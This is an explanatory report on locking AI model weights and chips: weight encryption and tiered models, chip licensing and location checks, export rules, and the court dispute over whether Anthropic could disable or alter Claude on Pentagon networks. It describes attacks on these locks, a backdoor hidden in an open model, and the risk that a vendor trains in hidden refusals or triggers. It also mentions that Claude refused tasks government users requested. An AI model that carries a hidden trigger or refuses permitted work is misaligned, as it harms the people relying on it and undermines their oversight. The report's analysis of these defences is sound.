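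They then gave the attacker part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, and knowing 85% helped hardly more than knowing 5%. The third attack looked for traces in the sizes of the weights. A simple detector could partly identify which pieces belonged to the swappable set, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 54%, but it could not tell which piece went where.

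These results are encouraging, but the fine-tuning result may not carry over to skills. One invented biography contains no information about another, so training on half of them cannot teach a model the rest. Training the public model on Spanish text, however, will teach it some Spanish regardless of what is locked behind the key, and the same is presumably true of writing exploits. The lock on a dangerous skill is weaker if the hidden training makes that skill easier to relearn than to learn from scratch, and the biography test cannot show whether it does.

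El Feghali and colleagues also acknowledge that they offer no cryptographic proof and did not test an attacker who uses a lot of computing power to search systematically for the swaps. They say larger models might also leak in new ways.

The key's small size makes it convenient, but also means an authorised user could leak it in an email. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take up an estimated 266 kibibytes, compared with 1.9 gibibytes for a removable module with a similar effect.

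### Taking out the weights that matter most

AdaLoc, the scheme by Wang and colleagues, uses some of the model's own weights as the key. The developer finds a small set of especially influential weights, stores their true values and replaces them in the file with damaging ones. A user who has the true values can restore the full model. Without them the file is useless, whereas a tiered model still gives the public something to run.

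AdaLoc is designed for models that change often. With earlier locks of this kind, further training could undo the damage to the locked model, so that it worked without the key. AdaLoc confines every update to the weights in the key. The locked file never changes, so the developer can update customers' models by sending only a new key.

On CIFAR-100, which tests how well a model sorts images into 100 categories, accuracy without the key was about 1%, no better than guessing. With earlier schemes, an unauthorised user still got about 85% accuracy across the tests after an update. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect and retrain the locked model but has little of the original training data. They tested image classifiers and fairly small language models such as BERT, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a current chatbot.

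A developer could refuse to send a customer the next key. That customer would miss the update but keep the version already unlocked.

### Binding the weights to a chip

*Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, hides the key to the weights so that the customer can't pass it on. It encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, which is too long to guess, then encrypts that key and the identity of the approved application in a package that only one particular chip can open. The chip's own secret is in microscopic fuses that no software can read. The package has no expiry date, so once the device has it, the developer can't later refuse to release the key, as it could with a key server.

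Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, instead derive the key from physical quirks of the machine. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to perform a series of operations. This is convenient but has less than 20 bits of randomness, or at most about a million possibilities. For a small image classifier, they estimate that cracking their best lock would take 1.3 × 2ᵇ seconds for a fingerprint of *b* bits. With 20 bits, this is about 16 days of computing, which an attacker could divide among many machines. The start-up state of a memory chip provides more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but using it requires firmware that does not yet exist.

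Their best lock takes longer to crack because a wrong guess produces weights that look statistically normal, so the attacker has to run the model to test each guess.

They also tested "soft" locks, which make a model perform badly unless it runs in an approved number format or compression level. An attacker can get around these locks by imitating the approved set-up on other hardware, although this roughly halved the model's speed in one test on a language model.

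*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts part of the model's calculation in the chip. The developer chooses a group of neurons in one layer and a secret way to shuffle their outputs, *K*, then builds the inverse of *K* into the published weights. An approved chip applies *K*, using a secret in tamper-proof storage, and the two cancel. An ordinary chip leaves the outputs unshuffled, so the model produces poor answers.

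Scrambling neurons at random would do little damage, because large models tolerate a lot of disruption. Removing a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B, for instance, lowers its performance only slightly. Li and colleagues therefore scramble the neurons behind a few unusually large values on which the model depends. They also mix the signals together until every part of the key matters about equally, because otherwise an attacker would need to unscramble only those few neurons. They report that the lock withstood a broad range of attacks that compare guesses with an unlocked model's answers, and that a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

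Locking a model to a chip restricts only that model, whereas a chip that itself required a licence would run no model without one. Li and colleagues suggest that one activated chip could give access to all of a developer's current and future models. A thief who stole the chip would presumably gain the same access.

### Stolen files, stolen keys and disloyal customers

All of these schemes protect against theft of the locked file alone. They differ mainly in what an authorised customer can give away.

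| Scheme | A thief copies the file | A thief gets the key | An authorised holder defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested key release | The thief has an encrypted file | The thief can decrypt that file anywhere | The holder can use the model until the next key request, but must break the protected machine to copy it |
| Tiered models of El Feghali and colleagues | The thief has the public model, as everyone does | The thief has the private capabilities for good | The holder can share the key or the rearranged model |
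| AdaLoc, by Wang and colleagues | The thief has a model that guesses | The thief has the full model | The holder can share the restored model |
| Fingerprint lock of Clifford and colleagues | The thief has an encrypted file | The thief can decrypt it on other hardware | The lock is not designed to stop someone who has approved hardware |
| LLA, by Li and colleagues | The thief has a badly degraded model | The thief can undo the scrambling on any chip | The holder can lend or sell the chip, but has no working copy to share |

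Replacing a stolen key protects only files that the developer encrypts afterwards. A thief who has both the old key and the old file can still open that file, whatever the developer changes later.

Combining the two approaches makes sense. Wang and colleagues expect protected hardware to store and release AdaLoc's key. A developer could likewise send a tiered model's key only to attested machines that perform the swaps in protected memory. The customer would then never see the key, and the developer could refuse to release it again. The public could still download the basic model.

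A defecting customer has another option that no lock on the weights prevents. It can ask the model a very large number of questions and train a substitute on the answers. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, prove under simplified assumptions that copying a model to within an error of ε takes at most a number of answers proportional to

(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *d* measures the model's complexity and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Halving the error thus takes about four times as many answers. For a large language model *d* may be so big that the formula offers little practical guidance, but it gives developers a reason to limit how many answers even an approved customer can collect.

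Cheng and colleagues also explain that the lock has to be part of the model's calculation. If a program only checks for permission before running the model, anyone with the file can find the check and delete it.

### The SL5 standard

The strictest published proposal for protecting weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would let them leave the developer's buildings only in encrypted form, on the way to another protected site. It sets out what a lab would need to withstand an attack by the most capable states, comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report. The document is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, and it concentrates on measures that a lab must plan years ahead to have by 2028 or 2029.

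The draft requires each AI chip that handles the most sensitive models to keep its cryptographic keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer can't access. It also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between the two people, much as the two-person combination locks on nuclear weapons did.

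The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated single-site networks inside a larger network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there. Chips must verify each other's identity and firmware before exchanging data. They also need tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, which may include erasing the data when someone interferes.

The most distinctive requirement is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure, but at one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to get out. The cap works even when nobody has noticed the theft, but only if the model is much larger than the output the lab needs to send. It could also make training across several sites impractical.

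Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected environment to isolate their memory, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Today's chips also lack a defence against an attacker who combines individually approved operations to leak data. Such features take years to design, so labs would have to ask for them well before the chips exist.

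The draft is meant for a lab that uses its best model internally, especially to automate AI research. It would not help a hospital that wants to run the model in its own server room.

### Models that anyone can download

Most open-weight models have none of these locks, and nobody can revoke published copies. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that even merging a model with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections.

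The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures, which protect users by confirming that a downloaded file is the one the developer published. This check is useful because models can be tampered with. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models using a public dataset and a rented GPU. However, a signature doesn't let the developer control what users do with the model after they download it.

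In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A developer that withholds the key from a customer therefore denies that customer a given level of ability only until an open model reaches it. The delay may still be valuable, for example if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the closed model has found. It may be shorter or longer for a particular skill than for models in general.

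If the developers of the leading open models adopted tiered models, they could publish a model and hold back its most dangerous skills, which could extend the delay. They would have to choose this approach before training began.

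## AI chips that stop working without a valid licence

Nobody can take back a published model, but running or training a large one requires specialised chips, which a manufacturer can count and equip with a lock. In one design, called *offline licensing*, the chip does a fixed amount of computing and then stops until its owner supplies a new licence signed by a regulator or the manufacturer.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar scheme already on the market, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor they own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggested using renewable licences to enforce export controls on AI chips. An owner who had obtained chips illegally, or who refused a legally required check, would not get the next licence.

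### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version. Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then follows four steps:

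1. When it starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it does no computing.
2. It checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

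Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Clock cycles are a crude measure, because a weather forecast uses them up just as a dangerous training run does, but they are easy to count and are enough for turning a chip on or off. Designers could count something else, such as energy or memory transfers. O'Gara and colleagues note that an expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it.

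To revoke permission, the regulator stops issuing licences, and a chip without a valid licence stops working. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the design does not use an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. The legitimate owner of a disconnected data centre can still email the regulator a list of chips and carry the licences in on a storage device, which is why the scheme is called "offline".

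### How much computing a thief would get

Suppose a gang steals 10,000 chips and has the power and networking to run them all without a break. Each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. With *N* chips, *r* operations a second and *t* seconds of licence left, the gang gets

*N* × *r* × *t*

operations, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. A useful yardstick is 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that developers had to report under a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

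| Licence time left on each chip | Operations before the chips stop | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.35% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 365 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 126% |

Without licensing, the gang would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 289 days. Annual licences would barely hinder a gang that struck just after renewal, while weekly licences would let it complete only a small fraction of the run. A thief who strikes at a random moment would have, on average, half the licence period left. The number of stolen chips matters as much as the time available. With 100,000 chips, a gang would reach that total in 29 days, so a regulator might want shorter licences for the largest sites.

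In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Thieves who unplugged the chips to take them away would get only the unused licences stored on the chips. The figures in the table apply better to someone who seizes a running data centre and keeps the power on.

Short licences protect much less against misuse of a finished model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to generate each token. Even at a quarter of the efficiency assumed above, the stolen chips would generate more than 400 billion tokens in one day. A gang with a downloaded model and a list of targets could do a lot of harm with that much output.

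The calculation also assumes that someone has reported the theft. If the registered buyer is the smuggler, the buyer can keep applying for licences and claim that the chips never moved. Petrie proposes random inspections, after which the regulator would stop renewing the licences of any missing chips.

### Protecting the counter and the keys

The owner of a licensed chip has unlimited time to attack it. The obvious attack is to install firmware that doesn't check for a licence. *Secure boot* prevents this by starting the chip only if its firmware has the manufacturer's signature. The owner might then install a genuine but older version from before licensing, so the chip also needs *rollback protection*, which stores a minimum version number that can be raised but never lowered. Even one signed version with an exploitable flaw can undermine both defences, because an owner who never updates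 past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

The record of used licences needs the same kind of one-way memory, or the owner could restore an earlier state and use a licence twice. Chips can keep this record in microscopic fuses, but Petrie guesses that a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days, while daily licences would need more than 1,800 fuses. The chip could avoid this limit by sending the regulator a fresh random number and accepting only a licence made for that number, but its owner would have to contact the regulator at every restart.

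Owners who expect a cut-off may also stockpile licences. Before issuing more licences, a regulator could require signed proof from each chip that it had used its earlier ones.

NVIDIA's product description of the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred from this in 2024 that a firmware update might add licensing to new and existing chips within a year, while a more robust hardware version would take two to four years. Someone who physically altered the chip could defeat the update, but Petrie expected such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

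A stolen signing key would be far worse than one altered chip, because the thief could write valid licences for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators. The manufacturer's firmware key needs equal protection, including from employees who might use it to sign firmware with a back door.

To resist physical attacks, Petrie's 2025 design divides the lock among thousands of small circuits on the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and has its own allowance. An attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Later permissive action links were similarly buried inside the warhead. In the main version, the circuits contain only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Ten thousand of them would take up about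 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Petrie wants the design to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and treats an attack by a government as a harder case.

The allowances in this design return to zero whenever the power goes off. If a storm cut both the electricity and the internet connection at a hospital that ran its own AI chips, the chips would stay off even after the electricity returned, until someone delivered new licences. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would cover a broken connection but not a power cut. For emergencies, the paper suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on storage devices.

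### Chips that enforce more detailed rules

A licence of this kind applies regardless of what the chip is computing. *Memo* (2024) proposes *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, which would add a secure processor that inspects each job before the AI chip can run it. The processor could require a licence only for jobs above a certain size. It could also require safety tests during large training runs, or encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on chips with the same protection.

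Governments could change these rules without replacing the hardware by jointly signing an update. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents the idea as a way to support international agreements on a technology that is intangible and has many uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes international governance as the most distinctive use of these chips. Each party could check its rivals' compliance without reading their code or data.

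The secure processor has to resist tampering by a state that owns the chip and badly wants to break the rules. *Memo* proposes a case with a fine mesh or radio sensors to detect tampering, and a charge of nanothermite, a fast-burning metal powder, to destroy the chip. In one variant, a powered circuit prevents ignition, so cutting the power would set off the charge. The chips would then need batteries and a power supply during shipping, which *Memo* compares to refrigerated transport. This is an extreme form of failing closed, because an owner whose battery failed would lose the chip permanently.

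The components were still immature in 2024. *Memo* rated their readiness at levels 2 to 6 on a standard engineering scale and set a target of at least 7. It predicted that a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

### Measuring where a chip is

A smuggler who keeps applying for licences may still be detected because the chips are in the wrong country. *Location verification* checks for this by timing signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its own private key. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

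Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal had 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometres. The chip could therefore be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

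A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or a detour or network congestion may have delayed the signal. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that estimate distance more tightly by using typical internet delays, but a smuggler can fool them by renting a private line that is faster than the typical route. An estimate based on the speed of light is more trustworthy because no private line can exceed that limit. However, a regulator that relies on it will more often be unable to rule out that a chip is in a forbidden country, especially when an honest owner keeps the chip near a border.

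The check locates whatever holds the chip's private key, which may not be the chip. An owner who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer the challenges and ship the chip elsewhere. Attackers could also overload the timing servers or tamper with their clocks. If a chip doesn't answer, it may be stolen, broken, switched off, or in a secure data centre that its owner keeps offline, and someone still has to go and check which.

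Location checks and licences would work well together, because a regulator could require chips to pass a location check before each licence renewal. If a buyer had moved the chips, the check would reveal this, and the chips would stop working when their licence expired.

### What exists at the end of 2026

In 2025 NVIDIA began offering customers an optional program that indicates which country a chip is operating in, Wccftech reported. The program, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. It collects readings such as temperature and power use, and once a day it can verify signed evidence that a chip's firmware is genuine. NVIDIA offers this check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100. The program is read-only, so it cannot turn a chip off.

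On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location from server data and signal delay, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the total, since one of the largest data centres can hold several hundred thousand. NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalty for customers who don't comply.

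Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but the November announcement makes his account easier to believe.

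*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one still needed a final vote, and congressional leaders had yet to release the text.

The Chip Security Act would require much less than a licence. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department can choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, so inspections should be random. The strictest option, regular location signals, would help officials find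 a diverted chip but would leave it running. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also directs the department to study further safeguards, and licensing could be one of them.

### The dispute over off-switches

Supporters of licensing want a way to act after chips have left the factory. Export controls apply at the point of sale, while licensing lets the government decide again every week or month whether the chips can keep working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button" that could halt large-scale AI development on chips already in use if the risks turned out to be worse than expected.

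NVIDIA opposes building kill switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA prefers optional software that the user controls, but fifteen months after the post it made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers.

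Much of this argument concerns secret remote controls, which offline licensing does not need. Engineers could publish the design, and it would not give anyone access to the owner's data, unlike the Clipper Chip, which let the government gain access. But NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure applies to the signing keys. Someone who destroyed every copy of a key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign. The last of these is essential, because backups alone would give thieves more places to steal a key from.

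The harm from a mistaken shutdown also depends on which chips have the lock. NVIDIA lists medical scanners and air-traffic systems among the machines that use its products. CNAS would mainly restrict specialised data-centre chips, which would spare a hospital's scanner but not a diagnostic model the hospital uses through the cloud.

Foreign buyers have reason to dislike a lock that Washington controls. China's internet regulator demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. NVIDIA denies that the backdoor exists. A real switch would presumably cause more trouble than the suspicion of one.

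Petrie replies that a lock could increase sales, because the government might allow exports that it would otherwise ban. This argument is persuasive for customers who could not otherwise buy the chips. But a customer in an allied country who can already buy unrestricted chips gains nothing from the lock and has a reason to look for another supplier. Letting several governments sign the licences might reassure such customers, if they trust at least some of those governments.

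Chips already sold are the hardest problem for the scheme. Governments could require the firmware update, or NVIDIA could make it a condition of the warranty, but smugglers have no warranty to lose and will not install it. These chips will matter less for training as they age. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. If that continued for three years, a stock of chips large enough to train a leading model today would provide less than a sixty-fourth of the computing needed to train one then. The chips would still run today's open models as well as they do now.

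### Renting chips from abroad

A data centre in Malaysia could have a valid licence for every chip, pass every location check and show an inspector full racks, while a Chinese company barred from buying those chips used them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that four Southeast Asian countries rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States restricted exports to China. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies, and this appeared to be legal.

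A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a government licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. This licence is a legal document and has no effect on the chip.

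The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the speed assumed in the theft example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips, but a customer who stays below the limit could still run many copies of an existing model.

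Capacity at linked data centres counts together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later offers the capacity to a Chinese company, it needs permission even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to keep serving them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content.

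All of this depends on knowing who the data centre's customers are. The rule requires exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and to resolve any gaps before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A regulator that licenses chips could refuse the next licence to a data centre that hid a customer, but it would first have to find the customer. A front company with convincing papers could pass the ownership check, and a thief using a legitimate customer's account would not appear in the records.

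The extra checks also burden honest customers. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". His company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get approval.

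The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. It now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. NVIDIA has asked Congress to put the remote-access rules into law, and the AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have also agreed to include in the defence bill, would do so for Chinese AI companies.

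## Claude on classified Pentagon networks and the dispute over who can switch it off

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon had been running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on classified networks. Anthropic said under oath that it had no means of doing either. Foreign buyers of American AI chips have a similar worry, that Washington could switch off their chips.

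### A fixed copy on a government network

The Pentagon began working with Anthropic in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and simulation among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

The fullest public account of the arrangement is Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic trained special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national-security customers. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, and Claude Gov handles them better. Anthropic had therefore already changed the model itself to give the Pentagon a version with different capabilities.

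Anthropic delivers a trained model, and the government tests it in several layers before approving it. A third party's cloud platform then runs the model inside an area that the government secures. The deployed copy does not learn or change on its own. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore in a declaration that both the government and the cloud provider must approve any update. He also swore that Anthropic has no back door or remote kill switch and cannot see the prompts that military users type. According to the brief, Anthropic's engineers can work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

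Anthropic therefore has none of the controls a provider usually has over a cloud-served model. It cannot run classifiers on requests, monitor use or suspend accounts. The Pentagon decides who may log in. If someone steals an officer's credential, the Pentagon has to notice the theft and cancel the credential, because Anthropic cannot see who is logged in.

Anthropic can still write limits into the contract and, before delivering the model, train it to refuse certain tasks. But Anthropic told the court that it cannot enforce its usage policy in the Pentagon's operational deployments. If a military unit broke the terms, the company would have to learn of it from someone else.

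### "All lawful uses"

The contract dispute concerned two of those terms, Anthropic's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon raised no objection until September 2025, when the two sides were negotiating to put Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon then insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

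On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to commandeer Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would have little reason to commandeer a model it considered too risky to keep.

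Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation under two laws. Congress had written one of them with companies such as the Russian software maker Kaspersky in mind. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic and gave its own offices and contractors 180 days to remove Claude from defence work. It also told Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months.

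### Stopping, changing and withholding a model

In a March court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon said Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company felt its red lines were being crossed. These acts need very different kinds of access. To stop a running copy, Anthropic would need a connection to it or a trigger hidden inside it. Anthropic can change the next version during training, and it can refuse to supply further versions without taking any technical step.

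Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the copy of Claude already running on Pentagon systems. Its staff cannot log in to those systems, and it cannot change the model there without the Pentagon's approval. In the Pentagon's main document, a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" over the military, but Anthropic pointed out that the memorandum cites no attempt to disrupt an operation. The government eventually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

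The Pentagon has a better argument about the next version of Claude. Anthropic said it can influence its models only before deployment, so it could in principle train in a refusal, or even a hidden trigger, that appeared only in circumstances the Pentagon's testers had not tried. Its evidence that it cannot reach a deployed copy does not rule this out. Anthropic answers that the government can test any aspect of a model's behaviour before using it. Testing helps, but nobody can test every situation that might arise in a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

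Other companies' models pose the same problem, however. Anthropic argued that all large language models are opaque, and that replacing its two restrictions with "all lawful uses" would not make Claude any less so. A dishonest supplier could sign the Pentagon's preferred contract and still hide something in the weights, and Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have signed it without objecting.

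Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, suggested a simpler remedy at the hearing, according to Courthouse News. Hegseth could decline to buy future versions of Claude if he did not trust his tests to find hidden limits in them. Judge Gregory Katsas doubted the old version would be enough. AI would be "totally different" in three months, he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Both points are sound. Freezing a model protects the customer from later changes by the vendor, but the frozen copy falls behind, and the customer must trust the vendor again with each update it accepts.

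Little of either side's technical evidence bears on a refusal to supply. Anthropic said that if the Pentagon chose another company, it would help with an orderly handover. A static copy does not stop working merely because its maker refuses to provide the next one, although the customer may lose support and the legal right to use the model. In the end, the Pentagon itself ended the supply. It could have switched Claude off at once, but it gave itself up to six months to phase it out.

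### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review the designation made under one of the laws. The challenge to the other designation went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked it on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military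 contractors from any business with Anthropic.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

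The two results differ largely because the laws are worded differently. The law before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limit "manipulate" to hostile acts. The majority disagreed and held that training a model not to perform certain tasks manipulates its design, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

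The majority cited as evidence Claude's refusal of tasks that government users had requested, problems that Anthropic later resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The opinion also cites a disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

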